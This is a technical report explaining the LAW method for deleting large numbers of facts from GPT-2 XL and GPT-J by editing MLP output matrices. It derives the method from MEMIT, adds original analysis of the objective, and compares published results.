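# Unlearning facts by updating only the MLP layers of a language model: the LAW method and its assumption about where facts are stored

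## What does it mean to unlearn a fact, and which weights does LAW change?

*Large Scale Knowledge Washing* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, introduced LAW (Large Scale Washing), a method for deleting large numbers of facts from a trained language model. "Washing" means removing a large set of facts while harming the model's reasoning as little as possible. Reasoning here covers tasks that need no stored facts, such as arithmetic or questions about a text in the prompt. A fact is a triplet of subject, relation and object, for instance (ChatGPT, developed by, OpenAI), and the facts to be deleted make up the forget set. Most earlier methods train the whole network on a reversed objective, which makes it less likely to produce the unwanted text. LAW changes only the output weight matrices in some of the model's multi-layer perceptron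 (MLP) layers, on the theory that facts are mostly stored there.

### Why delete facts from a model

Language models memorise parts of the text they train on, and some of that text is private. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, lets people demand that companies erase their personal data. Machine learning researchers often take this right to cover the trained model as well as the dataset, though Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) note in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that this reading is still very much in dispute. Copyright is another motive for unlearning, and Wang and colleagues cite the lawsuit that The New York Times brought against OpenAI over its articles. A third motive is to remove hazardous knowledge. The WMDP benchmark scores unlearning methods by how far they lower a model's accuracy on questions about biology, chemistry and computer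 security, as Yoon, Jun and No explain in *Position* (2026).

The obvious remedy is to remove the offending documents from the training data and retrain the model from scratch. Researchers call this the "gold standard", but it is often too expensive for today's large models. Thousands of people might also file deletion requests, and Bogen and colleagues point out that even a company that handled them in batches could have to retrain many times.

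Retraining is also poorly suited to removing facts. A document is easy to find in a dataset and remove, but the fact that OpenAI developed ChatGPT appears in many documents, in different wordings, and a reader could infer it from others that never state it. Similarly, Bogen and colleagues point out that a model trained without any copyrighted images of Spiderman might still produce something that looks like him.

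For reasons like these, Yoon and colleagues would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for a narrower task. In their definition, the forget set is a precisely specified part of the training data, and the method succeeds if the resulting model is at least approximately indistinguishable from one retrained without that part. LAW does not meet this definition because its forget set is a list of triplets and there is no retrained model to match. Most of the field, including Wang and colleagues, uses the term more loosely for any attempt to make a model lose some piece of knowledge.

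### One transformer block, with "ChatGPT is developed by"

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each word is one token, the prompt "ChatGPT is developed by" has four, though a real tokenizer might well split "ChatGPT" into several. The model turns each token into a vector, which is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. The residual stream is a running sum to which every later layer adds its output. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains the whole architecture in terms of this sum.

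The model consists of a stack of blocks, and each block contains an attention layer and an MLP layer. If $h_{l-1}$ is the residual stream at one position as it enters block $l$, then

$$h' = h_{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_l, \qquad h_l = h' + \mathrm{MLP}_l(h').$$

(In some models, such as GPT-J, the two layers run in parallel, but this doesn't affect anything below.) Layers only add, so to remove something an early layer wrote, a late layer has to write the opposite.

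Attention moves information between positions. At "by", an attention layer computes a weight for each position up to and including "by", takes a weighted mix of information from the residual streams at those positions, and adds the mix to the stream at "by". This is how information about ChatGPT reaches the last position, where the model predicts the next token. Attention only moves information forward, so the position of "ChatGPT" receives nothing from the later words "is developed by".

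The MLP layer works on each position separately, with the same weights every time. At "by" it multiplies the vector by a first matrix, $W_{in}$, which produces a much longer vector. It then applies a nonlinearity to each entry (the original transformer set negative entries to zero and kept the rest). A second matrix, $W_{out}$, brings the result back to the length of the residual stream. Leaving out normalisation and constant terms,

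$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_{out}\,\sigma(W_{in}h).$$

$W_{out}$ is the output matrix, and it is the only kind of weight that LAW changes.

After the last block, a final matrix converts the residual stream at "by" into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model turns these scores into probabilities. "OpenAI" should get the highest score. Because the final stream is a sum, each score is also a sum (again ignoring normalisation), with a separate contribution from each layer. An MLP layer can therefore make "OpenAI" more likely by adding a vector that the final matrix maps to a high score for that token.

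Wang and colleagues ran their experiments on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, whose MLP layers have the two matrices just described. Newer models such as Llama 3 and Qwen3 use gated MLPs, which have three. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) gives the formula as

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_{down}\big(f(W_{gate}h)\odot(W_{up}h)\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The last matrix, $W_{down}$, plays the part of $W_{out}$. Mixture-of-experts models complicate things further. They replace the single MLP of a layer with many, called experts, and a router weights the experts' outputs for each token. Every expert has a $W_{down}$ of its own, and *MoEEdit* (2026) accordingly treats each expert as a separate memory that an editor has to deal with.

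### How a matrix can store a fact

$W_{out}$ maps an input vector, called the key, to an output vector, called the value. These are unrelated to the keys and values in attention layers. In the running example, the key is the vector that reaches $W_{out}$ when the model processes "ChatGPT is developed by", and the value is a vector that pushes the prediction towards "OpenAI".

This view of MLP layers goes back to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), which treats each neuron as a separate memory. The neuron responds to some pattern in the text, and one column of $W_{out}$ holds what the neuron adds when the pattern occurs. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) instead treats the whole matrix as one memory. The key is then the entire vector of neuron activations, so a fact can spread over every column. LAW uses this second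 version.

The arithmetic is older than language models. Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, who used it to edit image generators, trace it to classic work on associative memory. To store pairs of keys $k_i$ and values $v_i$, add up the products $v_i k_i^T$:

$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^T.$$

If the keys have length one and are at right angles to each other, multiplying $W$ by any key returns exactly that key's value.

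Two dimensions are enough to see it work. Let the key for "ChatGPT is developed by" be $k_1=(0.6,\,0.8)$ and let its value, standing for "OpenAI", be $v_1=(2,\,1)$. For "Windows is developed by" take $k_2=(0.8,\,-0.6)$ and, for "Microsoft", $v_2=(-1,\,3)$. The two keys are at right angles, since $0.6\times0.8-0.8\times0.6=0$. Then

$$W = v_1k_1^T + v_2k_2^T = \begin{pmatrix}1.2 & 1.6\\ 0.6 & 0.8\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}-0.8 & 0.6\\ 2.4 & -1.8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.4 & 2.2\\ 3.0 & -1.0\end{pmatrix}.$$

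Multiplying $W$ by $k_1$ gives $0.4\times0.6+2.2\times0.8=2$ from the first row and $3.0\times0.6-1.0\times0.8=1$ from the second, so the result is $(2,\,1)$, the value for "OpenAI". Multiplying $W$ by $k_2$ gives $(-1,\,3)$, the value for "Microsoft".

Subtracting $v_1k_1^T$ from $W$ removes the ChatGPT fact. The new matrix returns $(0,\,0)$ for the ChatGPT key and still returns $(-1,\,3)$ for the Windows key. Zeroing a single entry wouldn't do this, because none of the four numbers in $W$ belongs to the ChatGPT fact alone.

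Under this scheme, a matrix with $N$ columns can store at most $N$ pairs exactly. With more pairs, the keys cannot all be at right angles, and the matrix can only approximate the values, in the least-squares sense. Facts then interfere with one another. Suppose the Windows key had been $(0.8,\,0.6)$, which points in nearly the same direction as the ChatGPT key. Subtracting $v_1k_1^T$ would then also subtract $0.96\,v_1$ from the matrix's output for Windows. Any method that deletes facts by changing $W_{out}$ faces this problem, and interference is hard to avoid when the forget set contains hundreds of thousands of facts.

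Wang and colleagues read the key at the last token of the prompt, here "by", whereas Meng and colleagues read it at the last token of the subject, "ChatGPT". Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the key at "ChatGPT" cannot reflect the words "is developed by", and the value stored there has to serve any question about ChatGPT that might follow. The key at "by" can reflect both the subject and the relation, which makes it closer to a complete question.

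LAW does not change the attention layers or any $W_{in}$. For a given prompt, the model therefore computes everything as before up to the key in the lowest edited layer, where the same key now retrieves a different value.

### Removal and suppression

Wang and colleagues want the model, after washing, to complete the prompt with a random answer or with none. If it now produces "Google" or stops, two quite different things could have happened inside the model.

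Unlearning a fact can mean removing it or suppressing it. A fact is removed if the tests applied so far cannot recover it from the model's weights or internal states. It is suppressed if the model has stopped stating it but still contains the information. Removal in this sense is always provisional, because no test can prove that nothing is left, and a better test could later show that the fact was only suppressed.

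The small matrix shows why the model's answer isn't enough to tell whether a fact has been removed. Subtracting $v_1k_1^T$ once makes the ChatGPT key return $(0,\,0)$. Subtracting it twice makes the key return $(-2,\,-1)$, while the Windows key still works perfectly. "OpenAI" no longer comes out in either case, but the second edit leaves the fact in the matrix, since flipping the sign of the output gives $(2,\,1)$ back. That edit may even look more thorough, because it moves the output further from the original value. In a full network, a fact can survive in other ways too. Other layers may hold copies of it, or the edit may leave "OpenAI" in the residual stream and add something that outweighs it at the end.

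Low scores on the forget set can mislead in another way. Yoon and colleagues observe that a model retrained without the forget set may still give partly correct answers, just as a person might guess from the name ChatGPT alone that the makers of GPT-3 also made it. A model that refuses every question would score lower than the retrained model but resemble it less.

Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, sort unlearning methods by whether their designers intended to remove knowledge or suppress it, and review findings that many methods meant to remove knowledge may in practice suppress it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) adds a level between suppression and true forgetting, at which the knowledge is weaker inside the model but not gone. How much these differences matter depends on the use. Ren and colleagues suggest that suppression may be enough for filtering harmful answers,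 whereas data protection law may require strong guarantees of removal. A company that keeps its weights private also faces less risk from suppressed facts than one that publishes them, since anyone can inspect and retrain published weights.

Researchers need to do more than repeat the original question to tell the outcomes apart. Yoon and colleagues cite work in which supposedly forgotten content came back under each of three kinds of test. The easiest is to rephrase the prompt, translate it or wrap it in a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions). Researchers can also read the internal states directly, for example by training a probe, a small classifier, to predict the deleted object from the residual stream. In a relearning test, they train the edited model a little further and check whether facts that were not in the new training data return.

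## How does LAW compute its weight update?

LAW takes most of its method from MEMIT, which *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced for writing thousands of new facts into a language model at once. In one of the paper's tests, MEMIT wrote 10,000 facts from a question-answering dataset into GPT-J, and the share that the model answered correctly rose from 26% to 97%. Like MEMIT, LAW treats the output matrix as a memory, and it uses MEMIT's estimate of what that memory already holds. LAW also starts its search from a MEMIT edit, but it differs in what it then optimises.

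### MEMIT's formula for adding facts

Call the output matrix of one MLP layer $W_0$, and suppose that it stores $n$ pairs of keys and values. Write the keys side by side as the columns of a matrix $K$, and the values as the columns of $V$. The least-squares fit to these pairs is

$$W_0=\arg\min_W \|WK-V\|^2,$$

where $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of the squares of all entries. Setting the derivative to zero gives a condition that such a matrix must satisfy:

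$$W_0KK^T=VK^T.$$

MEMIT assumes that pre-training arrives at the kind of solution this regression would give, although language models aren't trained by solving it. This assumption is weaker than it looks, because $W_0$ fits any list of keys exactly if each key's value is defined as whatever $W_0$ currently returns for it. The important choice is which keys go into $K$, because the edit will protect the outputs for those keys.

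To add new facts, MEMIT appends their keys $K_e$ and the desired values $V_e$ to the list and solves the regression again for a new matrix $W_0+\Delta$. The condition becomes

$$(W_0+\Delta)(KK^T+K_eK_e^T)=VK^T+V_eK_e^T.$$

Subtracting the old condition gets rid of $V$. Write $R=V_e-W_0K_e$ for the gap between the desired outputs and the current ones, and the rest rearranges to

$$\Delta=RK_e^T(KK^T+K_eK_e^T)^{-1}.$$

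For a single new fact with key $k$, the edited matrix closes a fraction $s/(1+s)$ of the gap, where $s=k^T(KK^T)^{-1}k$. This $s$ is large if $k$ points in a direction that is rare among the existing keys, and small if the direction is common. MEMIT therefore edits unusual keys almost completely and common ones only a little. Its predecessor ROME, which edits one fact at a time, always closes the whole gap. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) treats the two as versions of one objective, which preserves old associations while memorising new ones. ROME imposes the new value as an exact constraint, whereas MEMIT adds the error on the new value to the sum of squared errors it minimises.

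MEMIT finds $V_e$ by gradient descent with the model's weights frozen. For each fact, it searches for a vector that, when added to the residual stream at the highest edited layer, makes the model predict the new object. During the search, it puts various random texts before the prompt so that the vector works in more than one context.

The other ingredient is $K$, which nobody can list. Fortunately the formula uses only the product $KK^T$, a square matrix that records how heavily the keys use each direction. MEMIT runs ordinary text through the model, averages $kk^T$ over the keys that reach the output matrix, and scales the result:

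$$KK^T\approx\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[kk^T].$$

For GPT-J, the text was 100,000 samples of Wikitext, a dataset of Wikipedia articles, and $\lambda$ was 15,000. A higher $\lambda$ gives the old associations more weight. When Meng and colleagues varied $\lambda$, higher values preserved the model's other behaviour better, but the model learned the new facts less well. The best compromise was around 10,000.

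Wikitext may not suit every model. When Wang and colleagues tried to adapt MEMIT to LLaMA-2-7B, its success rate never passed 0.75, compared with over 0.96 on GPT-2 and GPT-J. They suspect the cause may be that Wikitext is too unlike LLaMA's training data, but they think it could equally be a poor choice of layers or of $\lambda$.

MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, since smaller changes to each matrix are less likely to disrupt the model. Layer outputs add up in the residual stream, so several small edits can have the same effect as one large edit. In GPT-J, MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8. It targets a sixth of the required change at layer 3, reruns the model to get the new keys, and then targets a fifth of the remaining change at layer 4. It continues upwards in this way until layer 8, where it targets all of the remaining change.

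### Unlearning by adding an end-of-text answer

An editing method that can change a model's answer from "OpenAI" to "Google" can also change it to the end-of-text token, which GPT models produce when a document is over. Given "ChatGPT is developed by", the edited model should stop. *Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines unlearning as the special case of editing in which the new answer is a refusal or an "empty set" response.

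*Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues, 2026) reuses MEMIT's formula in this way to delete everything a model knows about one entity, such as the actor Jackie Chan. Han and colleagues found that the vectors for different prompts about the same person can point in conflicting directions, so that some facts survive. They add a penalty that keeps the edited states for all the prompts close to one another.

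Wang and colleagues object to the approach for a different reason. It adds an association for every fact it deletes, and a model's capacity is finite. After the edit, for example, the matrix has to store that the developer of ChatGPT is the end-of-text token. With hundreds of thousands of facts to delete, these additions might well disturb other abilities, and they hoped that plain deletion would do less harm.

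A further problem is that MEMIT's formula can leave the output short of the new value, as a small calculation (not from any of the papers) shows. The earlier two-by-two matrix returns $(2,1)$ for the ChatGPT key and $(-1,3)$ for the Windows key. The keys have length one and are at right angles, so $KK^T$ is the identity matrix and $s=1$ for the ChatGPT key. If the value for "end of text" is $(0,-3)$, the matrix edited with MEMIT's formula returns $(1,-1)$ for the ChatGPT key, which is halfway between the old value and the new one.

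It stops midway because the old ChatGPT pair is still in $K$ and $V$. MEMIT's derivation treats every edit as an addition to the list, so the fact that should disappear is among those the update is meant to preserve. In a real model, edits in later layers can make up some of the shortfall.

### From adding facts to deleting them

LAW's derivation starts from this point. The keys of the facts to be washed, $K_w$, are already among the columns of $K$, so deletion ought to mean fitting the matrix again without them. If $K_2$ and $V_2$ hold the remaining pairs, the first version of the objective is

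$$\min_\Delta \|(W_0+\Delta)K_2-V_2\|^2.$$

This has a closed-form solution, but computing it requires $V_2$, which is as unknowable as $V$. Wang and colleagues therefore rewrite the objective as the error on all pairs minus a multiple of the error on the washed pairs:

$$\min_\Delta \|(W_0+\Delta)K-V\|^2-\gamma\|(W_0+\Delta)K_w-V_w\|^2.$$

Setting $\gamma=1$ gives the first version, since the subtraction leaves only the remaining pairs. A larger $\gamma$ also favours matrices that get the washed facts wrong.

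Both terms simplify. Expanding the first gives

$$\|\Delta K\|^2+2\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Delta K(W_0K-V)^T\big)+\|W_0K-V\|^2.$$

The last part does not depend on $\Delta$. The middle part is zero because the condition $W_0KK^T=VK^T$ rearranges to $(W_0K-V)K^T=0$. That leaves $\|\Delta K\|^2$, the total squared change in the layer's outputs for ordinary keys. This step is exact, assuming $W_0$ solves the regression.

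The second term does need one. Since $V_w$ is unknown, LAW substitutes $W_0K_w$, the outputs that the matrix currently gives for the washed keys. These cancel, only $\Delta K_w$ is left, and the objective becomes

$$\min_\Delta \|\Delta K\|^2-\gamma\|\Delta K_w\|^2.$$

A good edit changes the outputs for the washed prompts as much as possible while changing the outputs for ordinary text as little as possible.

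The substitution looks innocent, but it changes what the method is doing. It amounts to assuming that the matrix fits the washed facts perfectly, and dropping a perfectly fitted point from a regression does not move the fit. Put $V_w=W_0K_w$ into the first version of the objective and $\Delta=0$ is already a solution, whatever the forget set. (Wang and colleagues do not remark on this.)

In the two-by-two example, removing the ChatGPT pair from the list leaves only the requirement that the Windows key return $(-1,3)$. The original matrix already meets this requirement, and it still returns "OpenAI" for ChatGPT. Under LAW's approximation, leaving facts out of the fit deletes nothing, so all of the forgetting has to come from the extra reward for changing the washed outputs.

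How large should $\gamma$ be? Wang and colleagues expected a good balance to be hard to find, so they turned one of the two terms into a limit:

$$\max_\Delta \|\Delta K_w\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{\|\Delta K\|^2}{\|K\|^2}\le\beta.$$

In LAW's final objective, $\beta$ limits how much the update can disturb ordinary text, and the search looks for the update that affects the washed keys most within that limit.

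As in MEMIT, the Wikitext estimate of $C=KK^T$ can be used without knowing $K$ itself. The numerator is $\mathrm{tr}(\Delta C\Delta^T)$ and the denominator is $\mathrm{tr}(C)$, the sum of the diagonal entries of $C$. MEMIT's $\lambda$ multiplies both, so it cancels.

$\beta$ limits the change in the outputs relative to the size of the *keys*, not the size of the original outputs $W_0K$. The same $\beta$ can therefore allow a much larger fractional change in the outputs of one layer than in those of another.

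### How LAW runs the search

LAW has to search for its weight update numerically, whereas MEMIT computes its edit from a formula. The search goes layer by layer from the lowest edited layer upwards, and the result depends heavily on the starting point.

LAW starts with MEMIT's own edit, using the end-of-text token as the new answer for every washed fact. Ecosyste.ms' *Large Scale Washing* (2024), an index page for the official code, reproduces the commands for LAW and plain MEMIT, which use the same end-of-text setting. Wang and colleagues set MEMIT's $\lambda$ for these edits between 20,000 and 100,000, depending on the model and dataset. LAW therefore still adds new associations before modifying the edit. The later search seems to pull the model away from the end-of-text answer, since Wang and colleagues report that MEMIT's models produce it more often than LAW's.

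The starting edit, $\Delta_0$, also fixes the budget. LAW computes how much of a disturbance $\Delta_0$ already causes,

$$\beta_0=\frac{\|\Delta_0K\|^2}{\|K\|^2},$$

and sets $\beta=1.1\,\beta_0$, so that each layer gets a limit suited to it. That leaves little room for simply making the edit bigger. Multiplying every entry of $\Delta_0$ by about 1.05 would use up the extra tenth, and any further gain has to come from changing the edit's direction.

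Wang and colleagues also tried fixed budgets on GPT-2 XL, using two common editing datasets, zsRE and CounterFactual. With $\beta=0.1$, the model retained 43% of the CounterFactual facts it could originally recall, compared with 19% after MEMIT alone. Presumably 0.1 was below $\beta_0$ in at least some layers, so the search had to shrink the edit. A fixed $\beta$ of 0.2 deleted the zsRE facts as thoroughly as $1.2\,\beta_0$, but average accuracy on the reasoning tests was about three percentage points lower.

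Wang and colleagues call the last part of the procedure successive elimination. Before updating each layer, LAW runs the model on the forget set and keeps only the facts that the model still answers correctly. The next layer's $K_w$ contains keys for those facts alone, so that the search doesn't include facts that are already gone.

The elimination step accounts for more of LAW's improvement over MEMIT on zsRE than on CounterFactual. On zsRE, GPT-2 XL retained 4.6% of the facts it could originally recall after MEMIT alone, 3.2% after LAW without elimination, and 0.6% after LAW with elimination. On CounterFactual, the corresponding figures were 19.3%, 13.5% and 10.9%, so most of the improvement came without elimination. In Wang and colleagues' tests, adding elimination slightly lowered most reasoning scores.

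Elimination can miss a fact that the first edited layer has only suppressed. LAW uses the model's answer to check whether a fact is gone, so it counts the suppressed fact as gone and doesn't target it when updating the later layers.

### What an exact solution would look like

Wang and colleagues describe LAW's objective as non-convex, so finding its best solution is not guaranteed to be easy, and as very sensitive to the starting point. They do not work out what that solution looks like, but for a single layer with a fixed set of washed keys, a few lines of linear algebra give the answer. The analysis below is original to this report.

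Write $M=K_wK_w^T$, the counterpart of $C$ for the washed keys. The version with $\gamma$ is then

$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\Delta(C-\gamma M)\Delta^T\big).$$

Every term in this expression is quadratic in $\Delta$, so doubling $\Delta$ multiplies the whole expression by four. If some edit makes it negative, scaling up that edit decreases it without limit, and there is no minimum. If no edit makes it negative, the best choice is to change nothing, although at the exact value of $\gamma$ that separates the two cases, some non-zero edits tie with zero. Tuning $\gamma$ could not have solved this problem, so a fixed budget was necessary.

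For the constrained version, assume that $C$ is invertible and substitute $B=\Delta C^{1/2}$. The problem becomes

$$\max_B\ \mathrm{tr}(BAB^T)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|B\|^2\le\beta\,\mathrm{tr}(C),\qquad A=C^{-1/2}MC^{-1/2}.$$

A row of $B$ of a given length contributes most when it points along the top eigenvector of $A$, the one with the largest eigenvalue. Call this vector $u$, with length one. If the largest eigenvalue is unique, every row has to be a multiple of $u$, and the best edit is

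$$\Delta^*=a\,u^TC^{-1/2},\qquad \|a\|^2=\beta\,\mathrm{tr}(C).$$

This is a rank-one matrix, so it computes a single number from each key and adds that multiple of a fixed vector $a$ to the output. The number is large for keys that lie in the direction where the washed keys are strongest relative to ordinary text. Washed facts hardly change if their keys have only a small component in that direction.

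A two-dimensional example shows what this can mean for individual facts. Let

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}10&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},$$

so that ordinary text uses the first direction five times as heavily as the second. The washed keys are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and $\beta=0.1$. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the distances by which the edit moves the outputs for the two keys. Since $\mathrm{tr}(C)=12$, the task is to maximise

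$$d_1^2+d_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad 10d_1^2+2d_2^2\le1.2.$$

Disturbing only the second key, as much as the limit allows, gives $d_2^2=0.6$. Disturbing both keys equally gives only $0.1$ each, a total of $0.2$. The best edit by this measure therefore leaves the first fact intact, though anyone who wanted both facts gone would probably prefer to disturb both keys equally.

LAW's objective sums squared distances, which doesn't measure how many facts the model forgets. Once an output has moved far enough for the model to lose the answer, moving it further achieves nothing, but the extra distance still counts toward the objective.

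On the same example, MEMIT's formula moves both outputs. If each fact starts with a gap of length one, it moves the first output by $1/11$ and the second by $1/3$, so it also favours the rarer key. This edit uses $\beta_0\approx0.025$. With LAW's usual $1.1\,\beta_0$, the exact optimum is $d_1^2=0$ and $d_2^2\approx0.17$. The total disturbance rises from about 0.12 to 0.17, and the first fact comes back completely because its output no longer moves.

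This is probably less of a problem with real forget sets. The two keys in the example have nothing in common, but thousands of real prompts may end in similar words and so have similar keys. One direction could then disturb many washed facts, though it would presumably also disturb other prompts that end the same way.

*Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning* (2026) presents a related method that also weighs effects on the forget set against interference with other data, using a weighted difference of two covariance matrices. Its theorem also gives the solution in terms of eigenvectors, but the method fixes an $r$-dimensional subspace in advance instead of relying on a single direction.

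### Why the starting point matters

The exact solution also leaves the direction of the vector $a$ undetermined, because the budget fixes only its length. In the two-by-two matrix, subtracting $v_1k_1^T$ deletes the ChatGPT fact, while adding it makes the ChatGPT key return $(4,2)$, which pushes the model towards "OpenAI" twice as strongly as before. LAW's objective scores these edits equally because they move the output by the same distance and disturb ordinary text equally.

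MEMIT's edit supplies the missing direction, because MEMIT uses gradient descent to find target vectors that make the model produce something other than the old answer. An experiment on GPT-2 XL suggests how much this direction matters. Wang and colleagues ran LAW with $\beta=0.2$ from two starting points, MEMIT's edit and a matrix of small random numbers. With the random start, 88% of the zsRE facts and 92% of the CounterFactual facts remained, compared with 0.1% and 13% when LAW started from MEMIT's edit.

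Wang and colleagues suggest that the random search gets stuck in a local optimum. The algebra for a single layer and a fixed set of keys is evidence against this explanation. The problem is non-convex, but every local maximum is global, so a search that climbs for long enough should reach the best value from almost any random start.

The random search may instead have stopped too early, or it may have come close to the true optimum, which can leave many facts untouched and move the others in directions that don't change the answer. The survival rates are compatible with both explanations. So are the reasoning scores, which barely changed after the random start, as one would expect from either an unfinished edit or one that mainly disturbs rare directions.

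This analysis shows what the objective rewards, and therefore where a much longer search would tend to move. LAW's final edits need not have rank one, because the procedure is a local search that starts from MEMIT's edit and may stop well short of the optimum.

Successive elimination also counters that drift. If one layer's edit deletes only the second fact in the example, the next layer has only the first fact left on its list. With the same $C$ and the same budget, it uses the whole budget on that fact and achieves $d_1^2=0.12$. Much of LAW's success may therefore depend on the parts that Wang and colleagues present as practical considerations.

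A later paper, *ZeroUnlearn* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026), edits the same output matrices and also steers the washed keys towards an end-of-text value. It explicitly constrains the direction of the change by requiring the new outputs to be at right angles to the old ones, so that no component of the old value remains in that layer's output. This rules out both the edit that doubles "OpenAI" and the one that flips its sign.

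LAW enforces the requirement by multiplying the whole matrix by a projection, a matrix that removes every component along the old values. The method still has a closed-form solution, but the projection applies to every prompt. In the two-by-two example, no output can have a component along $(2,1)$, so the closest the output for the Windows key can get to its value of $(-1,3)$ is $(-1.4,\,2.8)$.

Each additional fact can remove another dimension from the layer's output. The residual stream of GPT-2 XL has 1,600 dimensions, and the model could recall 26,896 of the facts in LAW's largest forget set. If the old values for those facts span the whole space, the projection leaves nothing. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend the closed form only for small forget sets and use a gradient-based variant for larger ones.

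## What did LAW's own tests show, and what have later comparisons added?

Wang and colleagues tested LAW on GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). LAW deleted more facts than MEMIT in every test, but lowered the models' reasoning scores slightly more. With the largest forget set, over 5,000 facts survived in each model. Four later papers test unlearning facts by editing the same kind of matrix in newer models, but none of them tests LAW itself, so they provide only indirect evidence about it.

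### How the tests worked

Two of the forget sets, zsRE (a question-answering dataset with 19,086 facts) and CounterFactual (20,877 facts), come from earlier work on editing. Wang and colleagues built a larger one, Wiki-Latest, from a Wikipedia dump. They used GPT-3.5 to turn triplets into sentences and obtained 332,036 valid facts from a million examples.

GPT-2 XL could answer questions on only 26,896 of the facts in Wiki-Latest (about 8%), and GPT-J on 40,182 (about 12%). These facts are each model's real forget set, because unlearning can't remove facts that the model never learned.

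Wang and colleagues test a model's recall of a fact by generating ten tokens from a prompt and checking whether they contain the true answer. They measure accuracy only on facts that the model could answer before unlearning, so an unedited model scores 100%. They also report QA-F1, which measures the word overlap between the output and the answer.

To measure reasoning, Wang and colleagues average the model's accuracy on three tests. In LAMBADA the model predicts the last word of a passage, in HellaSwag it picks the most plausible continuation of a text, and in ARC-Easy it answers school science questions. ARC-Easy is an odd choice because they define reasoning as tasks that need no stored facts, and science questions usually need some.

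Besides MEMIT, they compared LAW with five methods that train the model:

- FT trains it to produce the end-of-text token after each prompt in the forget set.
- ME-FT does the same but computes the loss only on the answer, and mixes in unrelated sentences.
- FT-UL trains on the forget set with a reversed objective.
- SeUL applies the reversed objective only to the answer.
- WOH (named after the paper *Who's Harry Potter?*) trains a second model further on the forget set and then pushes the original model away from it.

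### How much LAW deleted

The table shows the share of known facts that survived, and the average reasoning score, for LAW and MEMIT. All scores are percentages.

| Model and forget set | Known facts | Survived MEMIT | Survived LAW | Reasoning before | After MEMIT | After LAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, zsRE | 1,212 | 4.6 | 0.5 | 51.1 | 51.3 | 51.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, CounterFactual | 3,680 | 19.3 | 10.9 | 51.1 | 49.8 | 48.9 |
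| GPT-2 XL, Wiki-Latest | 26,896 | 29.7 | 19.3 | 51.1 | 50.3 | 48.3 |
| GPT-J, zsRE | 1,951 | 5.5 | 0.0 or 4.5 | 65.6 | 65.7 | 64.7 |
| GPT-J, CounterFactual | 5,702 | 20.6 | 3.1 or 8.6 | 65.6 | 65.0 | 63.9 |
| GPT-J, Wiki-Latest | 40,182 | 25.4 | 13.9 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 or 63.2 |

Some cells hold two numbers because the paper's main text and appendix differ. For GPT-J, the main text gives survival rates of 0.0% on zsRE and 3.1% on CounterFactual, while the appendix gives 4.5% and 8.6%. The reasoning averages for both datasets match the appendix, so the main text may combine results from different runs. The discrepancy matters most on zsRE, where LAW either deleted everything or barely beat MEMIT, depending on which figure is correct. For Wiki-Latest, the main text repeats the CounterFactual reasoning average of 63.9%, but the three test scores in the appendix average 63.2%.

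LAW's advantage is clearer on GPT-2 XL. On zsRE, about six facts survived after LAW, compared with 56 after MEMIT. On Wiki-Latest, about 5,200 survived after LAW, compared with 8,000 after MEMIT. That is over a third fewer, but both methods left too many facts for a company that had to delete personal data.

Most of the other baselines either forgot too little or left the model unable to predict text. FT-UL reduced accuracy on every forget set to zero, but perplexity on LAMBADA rose above ten billion. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and GPT-2 XL started at 10.6. On Wiki-Latest, ME-FT and SeUL had the same effect on both models, and WOH had it on GPT-J. These damaged models still score about 17% on reasoning, roughly what a model would get by failing all of LAMBADA and guessing on the other two tests.

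FT came closest to matching LAW at that scale. It left GPT-J with only 1.6% of the Wiki-Latest facts, but the model's average reasoning score fell to 48.7%.

The collapses are weak evidence about the best training-based methods. Wang and colleagues attribute FT-UL's failure to a fragile objective without more complicated regularisation, and other unlearning methods add a second objective to protect the model's performance on other data. MEMIT is therefore the more informative comparison.

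### Is LAW better than MEMIT, or only stronger?

Some results with other values of $\beta$ suggest that LAW doesn't outperform MEMIT simply by editing harder. LAW starts from MEMIT's edit and is allowed to disturb ordinary text 10% more. With the limit lowered to $1.05\,\beta_0$, GPT-2 XL still retained only 0.7% of the zsRE facts and 12.7% of the CounterFactual facts, compared with 4.6% and 19.3% under MEMIT.

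Raising the limit further deletes more facts and damages reasoning more. On CounterFactual, $1.5\,\beta_0$ left 6.6% of the facts and reduced the reasoning average to 46.0%. A fixed $\beta$ of 0.5 left 2.4% of the facts and reduced the reasoning average to 38.5%.

Wang and colleagues don't report a similar curve for MEMIT. They give only one value of $\lambda$ for each model and dataset, and for the largest forget set they used 100,000, which heavily favours old associations. A lower value would have made MEMIT forget more and probably lose more reasoning ability too. Without runs at lower values, it is hard to tell how much of the gap on Wiki-Latest comes from LAW's objective and how much from the cautious choice of $\lambda$ for MEMIT.

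### What the scores could have missed

On zsRE, the forgetting almost always carried over to rephrased versions of the prompts used for washing. GPT-2 XL answered 67.9% of the paraphrased questions correctly before washing and 1.4% after LAW, compared with 7.1% after MEMIT.

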